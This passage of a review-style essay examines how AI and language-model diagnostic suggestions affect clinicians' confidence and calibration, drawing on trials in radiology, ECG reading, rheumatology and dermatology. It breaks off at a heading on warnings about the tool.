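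The physicians rated their confidence in each final diagnosis from 1 to 7. Both the radiologists and the less specialised physicians were significantly more confident in right diagnoses than in wrong ones, which is evidence of some resolution. Gaube and colleagues conclude that physicians felt less confident about the inaccurate advice they relied on. The radiologists also rated the quality of wrong advice about one point lower than that of right advice on a seven-point scale, whereas the less specialised physicians rated it only 0.4 points lower.

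These results don't show that wrong advice lowered physicians' confidence, because the physicians gave no rating without advice. A physician who would have rated her confidence 4 on her own might rate it 5 after wrong advice and 6 after right advice. She would be less confident in the wrong diagnosis even though the wrong advice had raised her confidence. Some of the wrong diagnoses in the comparison also came from physicians who had rejected right advice, so wrong advice didn't cause them.

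The best-controlled evidence on wrong advice from a language model has the same limitation and a further one. It comes from a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, described in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The researchers gave six vignettes to 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Half could consult unaltered ChatGPT-4o recommendations, and the other half could consult recommendations in which the researchers had inserted errors in three of the six cases. Consulting was voluntary, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

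Reviewers who didn't know which group each physician was in scored the physician's list of diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 18 points. Since the flawed-advice group received wrong advice in only half of its cases, the effect in those cases was probably about twice as large.

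Both of these outcomes measure accuracy, and the trial reports no result for confidence. The misled physicians may have felt certain, or they may have adopted the model's answer with little conviction. The trial also compares wrong advice with right advice, so part of the difference may come from physicians in the error-free group who avoided their own mistakes by following the model. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, raises the possibility that the fluent, assured prose of language models makes clinicians more likely to accept errors, but it found no study that had tested this directly.

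### Wrong computer readings of ECGs

ECG machines have printed automatic diagnoses for decades, and researchers have measured clinicians' confidence in many ECG readings. In *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals*, Novotny, Bond and colleagues had 30 hospital doctors in specialist training, half of them in cardiology, read 100 ECGs three times each, with four weeks between rounds. In one round the doctors saw no proposed diagnosis. In another they saw a single proposal, which was wrong for half of the ECGs, and in the last round they chose from four proposals. They rated their confidence in every reading from 1 to 10.

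The cardiology trainees accepted 31% of the wrong proposals and the others 42%. The paper gives average confidence for the readings that the doctors got right:

| Mean confidence in right readings | No proposal | Right proposal | Wrong proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiology trainees | 7.95 | 8.40 | 7.76 |
| Other trainees | 6.96 | 7.47 | 7.05 |

A doctor who read an ECG correctly despite a wrong proposal must have rejected the proposal. Rejecting it seems to have cost these doctors little confidence, since they were about as sure as when they had seen no proposal at all. But the doctors who resisted were probably surer than average to begin with, and this selection could hide a real loss. (The published standard deviation for the 7.76 is 4.04, which is larger than a 1–10 scale allows with that mean, so at least one of the two figures contains an error.)

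Novotny and colleagues give no separate average for doctors who accepted a wrong proposal, but they do report the correlation between confidence and the quality of the reading. It was weak even without a proposal, at 0.21 for both the cardiology trainees and the other group. With wrong proposals, it dropped to 0.12 for the trainees and 0.15 for the other group. Right proposals also lowered it for the other group, to 0.12, so wrong proposals aren't the only thing that can weaken the correlation.

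*Automation bias in medicine* (Bond, Novotny and colleagues, 2018) reports on what appear to be the same 9,000 readings, with the confidence ratings standardised. Wrong automatic diagnoses reduced accuracy by 43% among the cardiology trainees and 59% among the others. They also lowered the doctors' confidence and made it a poorer guide to their accuracy. This fall in confidence is the most direct evidence against the idea that wrong suggestions generally make clinicians surer, but it comes from trainees at one hospital, who saw wrong diagnoses half the time and may have learned to distrust the suggestions.

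In *SPICED-ACS*, Knoery, Bond and colleagues showed 91 clinicians 36 ECGs from patients with chest pain and asked whether each showed a STEMI, a type of heart attack that needs urgent treatment. Most of the ECGs came with a percentage presented as the computer's certainty that the ECG showed a STEMI, but the researchers had generated these numbers at random. When the number was high, the clinicians' odds of answering correctly were about half what they were with no number.

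The clinicians rated their confidence in their own answers from 1 to 5, and these ratings didn't measurably depend on whether they saw a number or whether it pointed toward the right answer. As with the GPs, misleading information made their answers less accurate without measurably changing their confidence. However, the tests were broad and could have missed a change that occurred only with high numbers.

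### How well the evidence supports the claim

The evidence most strongly supports the modest claim that wrong suggestions make clinicians less accurate without lowering their confidence to match. This was the result for the GPs and in the middle-ear experiment, where clinicians rated their confidence before and after the suggestion. The ECG trainees' confidence did fall, but it also became less informative. The size of the effect is uncertain because so few cases included wrong advice.

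There is moderate support for the claim that clinicians become more confident when a tool confirms a mistake they have already made. Maron and colleagues found this among dermatologists, although their study was a small survey using images. The result is also plausible because a clinician who doesn't know she is wrong has no reason to discount the tool's agreement.

Clinicians may become more confident when a tool leads them to abandon a correct diagnosis, but this has not been established. The GPs' average confidence rose slightly even though the AI's advice led them to abandon 24 correct answers, and the Romanian radiology residents usually changed a category without losing confidence. However, neither result isolates the changes from right to wrong. There is also evidence against the claim. The dermatologists generally lost confidence after disagreement, and *Factors influencing the effectiveness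 of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, cites two studies in which wrong AI advice lowered users' confidence in their decisions, and one exception.

An experiment outside medicine came closer to separating the groups. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, participants made a decision, saw an AI's advice, then made a second decision and rated their confidence in it. They were more confident when they rejected wrong advice than when they wrongly followed it. When they correctly gave up a wrong answer, they were no more confident than when they made a mistake. Switching answers apparently left people unsure, whether the switch was right or wrong. If clinicians react similarly, those whose mistakes a tool confirms would be more overconfident than those it draws away from the right diagnosis, who would keep some useful doubt.

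### A design that would settle it

To test the claim properly, researchers would ask clinicians for an initial diagnosis and their percentage confidence in it, then randomly assign each case to a correct suggestion, a wrong suggestion or a chance to review the case without a suggestion. Clinicians who received a suggestion would then rate their confidence in both their initial diagnosis and the suggested one, regardless of which they chose. The researchers could report confidence separately for clinicians who kept a correct diagnosis, those who abandoned a correct diagnosis, and those whose initial mistake the tool repeated. To get enough clinicians in the last group, they could use the most common misdiagnosis of each vignette as the wrong suggestion.

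The experiment would have to be much larger than the GP study. If changes in confidence have a standard deviation of 20 points, 24 drawn-away answers are enough to estimate the average change to within about 8 points. Estimating it to within 3 points takes about 170. At the rate seen among the GPs, collecting that many would require roughly 700 answers given after wrong advice, or about 350 clinicians with two wrong suggestions each. The actual number would be somewhat higher because answers from the same clinician tend to be similar. Giving each clinician more wrong suggestions would reduce the number of clinicians needed, but they might stop trusting the tool.

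The ECG data may allow an easier first step. The 30 trainees each read the same 50 ECGs with and without a wrong proposal, giving 1,500 pairs of readings with confidence ratings. Novotny and colleagues could sort the pairs by whether the unaided reading was right and whether the doctor accepted the wrong proposal. The readings took place weeks apart, and half of the doctors saw the proposal first, so some differences within pairs would reflect memory or ordinary inconsistency. The pairs would still give a far better estimate than data from two skin lesions.

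## Whether tools leave clinicians better or worse calibrated overall

Over a run of cases, a clinician who uses a tool will see right and wrong suggestions, some that agree with her and some that don't. The net effect on her calibration gap is a matter of subtraction:

Change in calibration gap = change in mean confidence − change in accuracy

If a tool makes clinicians 18 percentage points more confident, it has to add 18 correct diagnoses per 100 cases just to keep the gap between confidence and accuracy the same.

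### The same rise in confidence, different gains in accuracy

Confidence rose by 18 points in both of the randomised trials led from the University of Marburg in Germany, but the calibration gap moved in opposite directions.

MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) describes ALLIANCE, a randomized study reported in a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Johannes Knitza and colleagues recruited 82 physicians in Germany and Norway, about a quarter of them rheumatologists. Each worked through three vignettes of rare diseases, taken from published case reports: Cogan syndrome, which inflames the eyes and inner ear; dermatomyositis, which affects muscles and skin; and familial Mediterranean fever, an inherited disease with recurring fevers. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, could use Prof. Valmed, a language-model tool certified for medical use in the European Union.

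The other trial used more typical cases. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026) gave 68 students vignettes with characteristic symptoms of rheumatoid arthritis, lupus and granulomatosis with polyangiitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels. Half of the students answered once, using any resource except a language model. Nearly all of them used Google. The others did the same, then consulted ChatGPT-4o and answered again. Their confidence in their leading diagnosis rose from 5.2 to 7.0 on a scale from 0 to 10.

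The table compares both trials with the brain-tumour study by Ruffle and colleagues, in which eleven radiologists predicted from scans whether a tumour would light up with contrast dye. The table treats ratings out of 10 as percentages, which is convenient but not strictly justified.

| | ALLIANCE physicians | Marburg students | Brain-tumour radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the tool alone | 33% | 72% | 82% |
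| Mean confidence, before and after | 39%, 57% | 52%, 70% | 69%, 72% |
| Accuracy, before and after | 22%, 33% | 46%, 77% | 70%, 74% |
| Calibration gap, before and after | +17, +24 | +6, −7 | −1, −2 |

(The students' 46% follows from their confidence and their published calibration gap.)

The physicians gained as much confidence as the students did, although the physicians' tool was right a third of the time and the students' tool was right more than twice as often. This may be partly coincidence, since the participants, cases and scales were all different. But clinicians usually can't tell how accurate a tool is on the cases in front of them, so there is little reason to expect their confidence to follow its accuracy. About two-thirds of the ALLIANCE physicians called Prof. Valmed trustworthy.

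Prof. Valmed's 33% accuracy is not unusually poor for cases like these. *Large language models rewrite the diagnostic rheumatology playbook* (Benavent, Roig-Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that general-purpose language models named the exact disease in 35% of 60 vignettes of rare rheumatic conditions, compared with 8.9% for older diagnostic programs. The ALLIANCE physicians ended up exactly as accurate as their tool. If they had matched a better tool and become just as confident, that tool would have needed to be right 40% of the time to keep the gap between their confidence and accuracy at 17 points, and 57% of the time to close it.

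In ALLIANCE, the gap grew from 17 to 24 points, but the size of this increase is uncertain because the tool group made only about 120 diagnoses. Chance alone could have shifted the 11-point gain in accuracy by 5 or 6 points either way, so the gap may have grown by as little as one or two points, or by more than ten. Syfrah (2025), a site that tracks trial registrations, lists confidence as one of six secondary outcomes, so the researchers probably didn't choose the size of the trial to measure calibration.

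Roemer and colleagues calculate the students' calibration gap and find them 7 points underconfident with the model. The trial's most striking result is that the right disease was among the students' top five diagnoses in 91.2% of cases with the model, compared with 47.1% in the control group. That result doesn't belong in the calculation, because the students rated their confidence in the leading diagnosis, not the list. Comparing their 70% confidence with 91.2% accuracy would make them look 21 points underconfident. The accuracy figures also compare two groups, whereas the rise in confidence from 5.2 to 7.0 occurred within one.

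### How much of the change comes from the tool

Physicians in the ALLIANCE control group were overconfident too, and their confidence also rose once they had help. In the trial's registration, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Evaluation of a Retrieval Augmented Large Language Model as a Diagnostic Copilot*, the control group has no access to Prof. Valmed and can use anything except a language model, so the help was presumably ordinary reference material, such as the online handbook UpToDate. MedPage Today, however, quotes the researchers as though both groups had used Prof. Valmed.

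Prof. Valmed can't have caused all of the overconfidence, because physicians in the tool group were already overconfident by 17 points before they saw any suggestion. Some of the later rise in confidence would probably have happened without the tool, since looking things up or spending longer on a case can also make physicians more confident.

By the same reasoning, most of the gain in accuracy can't be credited to the tool. The tool group improved from 22% to 33%, but the control group finished at 35%, a difference of about two diagnoses. The tool did save time, with physicians who used it averaging 94 seconds per case, compared with 206 in the control group.

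The two groups were about equally accurate in the end, so whichever was more confident was more overconfident. If the control group's final confidence averaged about 59%, it had the same 24-point gap, and Prof. Valmed was no worse in this respect than a handbook. If the control group's confidence was well below that, the tool left physicians more overconfident than ordinary resources would have. MedPage Today reports that the control group showed the same pattern but gives no confidence figures for it.

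There is some reason to suspect that Prof. Valmed does more harm than a handbook. In an exploratory analysis, Knitza and colleagues found that physicians relied on the tool too much and seldom too little. Only 36% of its users thought it was easy to fix mistakes when using it. But that analysis of reliance covered only the tool group, and physicians can also rely too much on a web page.

In the Marburg trial, a simple comparison of the two groups would overstate ChatGPT's effect on calibration. The control students were 28 percentage points overconfident, with 61% confidence and 32% accuracy. The other students were 7 points underconfident after using ChatGPT, a difference of 35 points. However, they had been only 6 points overconfident before using it, when they had done the same task with the same resources as the control group. So 22 of the 35 points were already there before they used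 ChatGPT, and the other 13 appeared afterwards.

It isn't clear why the groups differed so early. Chance may explain some of the difference, as each group had only 34 students. The students also knew which group they were in, and those about to get ChatGPT may have rated their first answers cautiously because they would get a second attempt. That could explain their lower confidence, though not their higher accuracy. If it did lower their first ratings, the later rise of 18 points overstates how much the model raised their confidence.

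### Knowing which diagnoses to doubt

The students' average gap was about as small after they used ChatGPT as before, but their confidence became less useful. Before they used it, each extra point of confidence out of 10 multiplied the odds that a diagnosis was right by about 1.6. Afterwards the figure was 1.03, so a student's confidence said almost nothing about whether she was right. (This estimate is shaky. Roemer and colleagues give two margins of error for it, from two analyses, and the wider one includes the earlier value.)

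One of the three cases probably explains much of the loss. It described a 20-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis who had had symptoms for four months. Of the 34 students with access to ChatGPT, 25 diagnosed her correctly before using it and 18 did afterwards. The model usually suggested juvenile idiopathic arthritis, a disease that begins in childhood, and the number of students who chose that diagnosis rose from one to 13. Two others asked the model about the age limit for the disease and kept their correct diagnosis.

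On the other two cases, the model was right in 67 of 68 conversations, according to the published percentages. The students then got 61 of 68 diagnoses right. Of their 23 remaining errors, 16 were in the arthritis case. Most students had read a wrong answer in that case, but it had the same layout, likelihoods and brief explanations as the right ones, so they had little reason to feel less sure there than on the other two cases.

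The radiologists' confidence predicted their accuracy better when they had decision support. Ruffle and colleagues compared the most confident quarter of each reader's ratings with the least confident quarter. On average, the most confident answers were more accurate by 15.5 percentage points without support and by 33.3 points with it.

That average covers twelve readers, eleven people and the AI model. The model's results come from the reverse arrangement, in which it received the radiologists' answers and confidence ratings. Working alone, it had assigned maximum confidence to all its errors, so it had plenty of room to improve. But it can't account for the whole increase. To raise the average by 0.178 on its own, the difference between its two accuracies would have had to grow by more than 2, and that difference can only range from −1 to 1.

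The paper also gives 0.333, with the same standard deviation of 0.116, for a different measure, the correlation between confidence and accuracy. The two results could match by chance, but a copying error seems more likely.

The figures for the radiologists alone are more reliable and show the same trend. Resolution, the difference between their mean confidence in right and wrong answers, rose from 0.70 points without the model to 1.49 with it on the ten-point scale. Each extra point of confidence was associated with about 5 percentage points more accuracy without the model and about 10 with it. Perfect calibration would require 10 if the ratings were read as percentages, with 7 meaning 70%.

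The study had only eleven radiologists, and each judged only 100 scans. A quarter of those is 25, so chance alone would typically shift one radiologist's difference between confident and unconfident answers by about 13 points. Ruffle and colleagues count eight of the eleven radiologists as well calibrated and self-aware with the model, up from two without it, but classifying individuals on so few scans is unreliable. The average improvement is too large to be explained by this chance variation, but some of it may come from familiarity, because the radiologists always saw the scans without the model first.

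A tool can improve radiologists' calibration even if they don't get better at judging themselves. Suppose a radiologist is right 70% of the time, the model is right 82% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they agree, they are right in just over 90% of cases. When they disagree, the model's answer is the better choice, but it is right only about two-thirds of the time. If she becomes more confident when the model agrees with her and less confident when it disagrees, her confidence will match her accuracy more closely. In practice, she and the model probably make some of the same errors, which would weaken the effect.

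Support also made experienced radiologists' greater confidence easier to justify. Radiologists with more years of practice were clearly more confident with or without the model, but they were significantly more accurate only with it. With the model, years of practice explained 38% of the variation in the radiologists' accuracy, up from 16%, and 76% of the variation in their confidence, up from 51%. There were only eleven radiologists, so one or two unusual ones could strongly influence these percentages.

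### Why the results differ

The tool's accuracy is the most obvious explanation, but it has to be the accuracy on the cases in the study, and relative to the people using it. ChatGPT was right in 72% of all conversations in the Marburg trial, far more often than the students were without it. In the arthritis case it was right in 18%, while 74% of the students had already made the right diagnosis. If the students' confidence was the same for every case, their calibration changed like this:

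| | Accuracy, before and after | Calibration gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Arthritis case | 74%, 53% | −22, +17 |
| Other two cases | 32%, 90% | +20, −20 |

The students' actual confidence surely varied from case to case, but the example shows how much the result of a three-vignette trial depends on which vignettes the researchers pick. One more case like the arthritis one would have reduced the students' underconfidence from 7 points to about 1, and two more would have made them slightly overconfident.

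The effect of a tool on calibration also depends on how overconfident its users are at the start. If the control students in Marburg had gone on to use ChatGPT and reached the same 70% confidence and 77% accuracy as the ChatGPT group, they would have gone from 28 points overconfident to 7 points underconfident, and the trial would have appeared to show a large improvement in calibration. The students who did use ChatGPT ended with those same figures, but they had started only 6 points overconfident and had little to gain. The ALLIANCE physicians started 17 points overconfident, so they needed their accuracy to rise faster than their confidence, but it rose more slowly.

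Physicians are more likely to start out overconfident on difficult cases, because their confidence falls much less than their accuracy. Most of the ALLIANCE physicians were not rheumatologists, and they had to recognise diseases that many of them may never have seen. In everyday practice they would probably be right more often and less overconfident, with or without a tool. A language model would probably be right more often too, so we can infer little from the trial about how Prof. Valmed would affect their calibration with common diseases.

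The choice of measure can change the conclusion. In ALLIANCE, physicians using the tool had the right disease on their final lists in 49% of cases. MedPage Today describes a separate probability for each diagnosis on the list, but the registration describes a single confidence rating for each case. If physicians took that rating to mean the chance that the right disease was on their list, their 57% confidence was only 8 points too high, not 24. In the brain-tumour study, the average gap barely changed, but resolution more than doubled.

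## What makes the effect larger or smaller

A tool's effect on calibration depends heavily on how accurate it is and how overconfident its users already are, but hospitals can't easily change either. They can decide when a suggestion appears, what comes with it, and what training or warnings clinicians get. Most experiments on these choices measured accuracy or how often people followed the tool. Few also measured confidence, so the effect on calibration often has to be inferred.

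### Before or after the first diagnosis

A physician who sees the tool's suggestions before forming an opinion may consider a disease she would otherwise have missed, and she has no earlier diagnosis to defend. But she may take the tool's answer as her starting point and interpret every finding to fit it. If she makes her own diagnosis first, she can treat the tool's agreement as a second opinion, though she may be reluctant to change her mind if it disagrees.

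*Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning* reports three online experiments with family physicians in England. The researchers expected an early list of diagnoses to work by creating doubt. The physicians read a short description of a patient, gave an initial diagnosis and rated their certainty from 0 to 10. In the aided cases, they then saw a list of possible diagnoses before receiving further findings.

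In the first experiment, 194 physicians diagnosed two patients, one with a list of about 20 diseases to help them. After further, ambiguous findings, their certainty in their initial diagnosis fell by 0.99 points with the list and 0.72 without it. The difference was in the expected direction but could easily be due to chance. In the second experiment, 248 physicians had a shorter list of 12 diseases, and their certainty rose by about 0.4 points with or without it.

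Certainty in the second experiment depended far more on the disease than on the list. It rose by 1.24 points for harmless diagnoses, such as pain from the chest muscles, and fell by 0.41 for serious ones, such as angina. The researchers had designed the further findings to be neutral, but a normal heart tracing makes muscle pain more likely and angina less likely. This variation between diseases would have made a small effect of the list harder to detect.

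In the second experiment, physicians also unexpectedly rated the supposedly neutral findings as more supportive of their initial diagnosis after seeing the list. Most of them had found that diagnosis on the list and may have taken this as confirmation. To test this, the researchers removed the most likely diagnosis from the list and showed the rest to a new group of physicians. The table includes only physicians whose initial diagnosis was the most likely one.

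| | No list | List with the physician's diagnosis | List without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in certainty about the initial diagnosis (points out of 10) | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| Share who changed their diagnosis | 18.0% | 9.4% | 18.9% |

The differences in certainty could be due to chance. But physicians changed their diagnosis significantly less often when it was on the list than when the researchers had removed it. The two lists were tested in separate experiments, so this isn't a randomised comparison. A list without the physician's own diagnosis had about the same effect as no list. The results therefore give little evidence that the lists created doubt, and some evidence that seeing their own diagnosis on a list discourages physicians from reconsidering it.

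These results are compatible with the earlier trial in which an early list made GPs more accurate, because those GPs didn't have to state a diagnosis and a level of certainty before they saw the list. Putting a number on one's certainty may make it harder to revise, so measuring certainty may have weakened the effect the researchers were looking for. The physicians' initial certainty was also only about 6 out of 10, which left less room for the list to have an effect.

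In a 2023 online experiment, Küper compared support given immediately with support given after participants had formed an opinion. The 103 physicians and medical students judged cases designed to bias them toward either diseases that come to mind easily or diseases whose typical patient resembles the one in the case. Support for the first kind of case showed how common the diseases were, and it significantly changed participants' probability estimates. Support for the second kind described typical cases and made no significant difference. Neither the timing of the support nor participants' confidence or experience significantly influenced whether they changed their estimates. However, an experiment of this size could miss a modest effect, and a changed estimate isn't necessarily more accurate.

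Timing did matter in a larger study of skin diagnosis, which Orson Xu and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account by Xu's department, Columbia University's DBMI, describes nearly 800 participants, from laypeople to primary care physicians, who used an AI that explained its diagnoses in plain language. Those who saw the AI's answer before forming their own deferred to it more. This was true even of physicians, who deferred particularly strongly when a written explanation came first.

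Deferring more to the tool is harmful only if it is wrong more often than the physician when they disagree. Suppose they disagree about 100 patients, and the tool is right about 55 of them and the physician about 30. If seeing the tool's answer first leads her to defer in 70 of these cases instead of 50, and she is no better at choosing when to defer, she gains about five correct diagnoses. If she is right about 55 and the tool about 30, she loses about five.

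A trial with a very accurate model fits this reasoning. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 US physicians work through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Some saw the model's analysis first, and the others gave their own answers first. Graders scored the answers, including the reasoning and proposed next steps. Physicians who saw the analysis first averaged 85%, and those who answered first averaged 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps alone, those who saw the analysis first scored 8.9 percentage points higher. The model alone scored close to 90%, compared with 75% for physicians using ordinary resources, so deferring to it was usually a good idea.

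Nearly all the physicians in both groups (96% and 97%) agreed that the model's recommendations had increased their confidence in their lists of diagnoses. But when the model went second, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps improved in only 36% of cases and fell in 8%. In many cases, physicians may have become more confident without improving their answers. They answered only one survey question about this, at the end, so we can't tell how often it happened or whether they were underconfident to begin with.

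Having the physician diagnose first keeps her judgment independent of the model's, but the model's analysis becomes less independent when it receives her answers. Everett and colleagues checked in 58 cases whether all three of the physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the model's own analysis. They did in 3% of cases when the model went first and in 48% when it had received the physician's answers.

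### Explanations and labels

A good explanation lets a physician check the reasoning behind a suggestion. If a tool suggests acute coronary syndrome, she may notice that its reasons leave out the difference in blood pressure between the patient's arms. Explanations could therefore make her more confident in correct suggestions and less confident in wrong ones. But they could also make her more confident in both, because a fluent argument sounds convincing even when its conclusion is wrong.

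The clearest measurement of how much an explanation adds to confidence comes from people with no medical role. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 master's students in science and technology subjects on visual puzzles that asked them to choose the missing panel of a pattern. The students answered each puzzle on their own, again after seeing an AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation of that answer. The explanation was either a written argument or a heatmap of the parts of the image that had influenced the AI.

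| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Mean confidence (1–5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The AI's answer improved accuracy without raising confidence. The explanation raised confidence slightly, by 0.20 or about 5% of the scale's range, with no gain in accuracy to justify it. Some of that increase may come from the extra time with the puzzle, because the study had no second-look control.

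Explanations can improve accuracy on other tasks. In another experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 80 students answered verbal reasoning questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. They got 72.5% right when they saw a language model's answer and explanation, and 48.5% when they saw only the answer. When the model was wrong, they found the right answer 47.5% of the time with the explanation and 27.5% without it. Written medical cases are more like these questions than like visual puzzles, although physicians also need medical knowledge to judge an argument. The experiment didn't measure confidence in each answer, so it can't show whether the students' confidence rose in line with their accuracy.

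Marking the relevant area of an X-ray had little effect on physicians' confidence. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) analysed diagnoses by 222 radiologists and physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Everyone received advice labelled as coming from either an AI or an experienced radiologist, with or without a mark on the image. The marks changed mean confidence by no more than 0.10 points on a seven-point scale, both for radiologists and for the other physicians. They raised accuracy by 5.7 percentage points among the non-radiologists and 3.4 among the radiologists, though the radiologists' gain was not statistically significant.

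If non-radiologists became more accurate without becoming noticeably more confident, the marks moved them toward underconfidence, though the seven-point scale can't show whether that improved their calibration. The experiment gave only correct advice, so it didn't test whether a mark on the wrong part of an image would make physicians more confident in a mistake.

The label had a clearer effect on confidence, but only among radiologists. They were 0.32 points more confident when they believed the advice came from an AI rather than a colleague, while the other physicians' confidence rose by only 0.06. The radiologists' accuracy was about 3 points higher with the AI label, but this could be due to chance. Gaube and colleagues found that the label didn't significantly affect how either group rated the advice's quality, so the radiologists didn't simply think the AI's advice was better.

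The format of an explanation can also affect whether physicians follow wrong advice. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues) describes a 2026 experiment in which 101 US radiologists assessed 20 cases, each with a short text and at least one scan. A control group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short reason for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

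| GPT-4's output | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over the control group | How often they gave GPT-4's wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% (first diagnosis) | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

(The ranges separate wrong diagnoses with a sound explanation from those with a faulty one.)

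Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians spot the model's errors. The last column supports this only when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the list. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning gave the model's wrong diagnosis about as often as those who saw the brief diagnosis. They did better partly because they followed correct advice more often, and partly because the model itself was more accurate when it reasoned step by step. When the researchers looked only at cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, accuracy was 90% with the brief diagnosis, 96% with the list and 94% with step-by-step reasoning, and the advantage of reasoning disappeared. Across all cases, the advantage remained after statistical adjustment for whether the advice was correct, so better advice may not fully explain it.

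The list's poor result is surprising, since a list should remind physicians of alternatives. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named diseases can look like a complete set, which discourages physicians from thinking of a sixth. The experiment didn't measure the radiologists' confidence in each diagnosis, so it doesn't show whether those who accepted the first disease on a list felt reassured that they had considered the others or remained unsure which of the five to choose.

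### Expertise and initial confidence

Experts have more knowledge to check a suggestion against. In the skin study, written explanations improved laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when it was wrong. According to Columbia DBMI, physicians' accuracy held steady even when wrong advice came with a convincing explanation, while medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced physicians did. Xu attributes this to experts comparing the AI's argument with what they already know, while less experienced people treat the argument as part of the evidence.

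Physicians aren't always this resistant. The 50 GPs who judged skin lesions with a fictitious AI mostly had less than five years' experience, and they gave up about half of their correct diagnoses after wrong advice. The two experiments used different images and AIs, so experience may not explain the difference. Küper found no significant effect of medical experience on whether people changed their estimates.

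Expertise doesn't remove the benefit of good advice. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, radiologists working on cases from their own subspecialty were 13 percentage points more accurate with step-by-step reasoning than without AI, about the same gain as in the whole sample. General radiologists also did better with step-by-step reasoning than with the list.

A person's confidence before seeing a suggestion seems to have a more consistent effect. Cohen and colleagues looked at 206 puzzles in which a student's first answer differed from the AI's. Each extra point of confidence on the five-point scale reduced the odds of adopting the AI's answer by 42%. The least confident students adopted it 82% of the time and the most confident 36%. The analysis was exploratory, but a relationship this strong is unlikely to be due to chance.

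The family physicians were also less likely to change their diagnosis when they were more certain of it, with or without a list. Each extra point of certainty on the scale from 0 to 10 multiplied the odds of a change by 0.80 in the first experiment on early suggestions and by 0.68 in the second. One step on a five-point scale covers as much of the range as 2.5 points on this scale, so these figures correspond to about 0.57 and 0.38 per step. More certain physicians also asked for fewer additional findings and judged the ones they saw as more supportive of their diagnosis.

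Holding on to a confident diagnosis is sensible if confidence is a good guide to accuracy. If it isn't, a tool will have the least effect on confident mistakes, which most need correcting. A physician who is 95% sure of acute coronary syndrome may dismiss a suggestion of aortic dissection that she would have taken seriously at 60%. This also limits push support, because she may see the suggestion and still not consider it.

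A tool's overall accuracy can give a misleading idea of how much to trust it in a disagreement. The students believed that the AI was right about 76% of the time, because the researchers had told them so. In the 206 puzzles where it contradicted them, the published percentages imply that it was right in only 108, or 52%. Some drop is normal, because the easy puzzles, which both the student and the AI get right, don't produce disagreements. (The 76% was also a rough average of two AIs, one of which was much less accurate.)

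### Feedback on earlier diagnoses

Clinicians rarely learn how their diagnoses turned out, so telling them might correct both their mistakes and their confidence. Staal, Katarya and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration*, tested this without a diagnostic tool on 125 Dutch medical interns, 116 of whom finished. The interns first diagnosed 20 chest X-rays, choosing from five possible answers for each. After each X-ray, a control group saw the image again, a second group learned whether they had been right, and a third received the correct diagnosis with an explanation of how to recognise it. All three groups then diagnosed ten new X-rays without feedback.

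The table shows the results for the ten new X-rays, with confidence ratings out of 10 converted to percentages, as in the paper.

| | No feedback | Right or wrong only | Diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49% | 65% | 68% |
| Mean confidence | 57% | 64% | 64% |
| Calibration gap | +8 | −1 | −4 |
| R² | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.19 |

Both kinds of feedback clearly improved accuracy, but their effect on confidence is less certain. Confidence differed significantly across the three groups overall, but no pairwise comparison was significant. The calibration gap shrank mainly because accuracy rose by 16 to 19 points while confidence rose by only about 6. The interns had learned to read X-rays better, which brought their accuracy up to the level of their confidence, but this doesn't show that they had become better judges of their own ability.

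Staal and colleagues measure calibration with R², the share of the variation in the interns' average confidence that goes along with variation in their average accuracy. The interns who received explanations were the best calibrated by this measure, but their R² was only 19%. R² doesn't depend on the general level of confidence, so it would stay the same if every intern became 20 points more confident. The interns who learned only whether they were right had a slightly smaller calibration gap than those who received explanations.

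Feedback didn't measurably improve calibration on the difficult X-rays, where R² was 0.01 or 0.02 in every group. The interns were overconfident mainly on these cases. Across all three groups, they got 40% of the difficult cases right with 54% confidence, and 65% of the easy ones right with 63% confidence. They were tested immediately after training, on new X-rays with the same five possible diagnoses, so the gains might be smaller a month later or with unfamiliar diseases.

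For clinicians who use a diagnostic tool, feedback would have to cover the tool's answers as well as their own. For example, a physician who learned that the tool often misses aortic dissection would have a reason not to feel reassured when it agreed with her diagnosis of acute coronary syndrome. The experiment with interns gives some reason to hope that this kind of training would help, but it is not direct evidence.

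### Warnings about the tool

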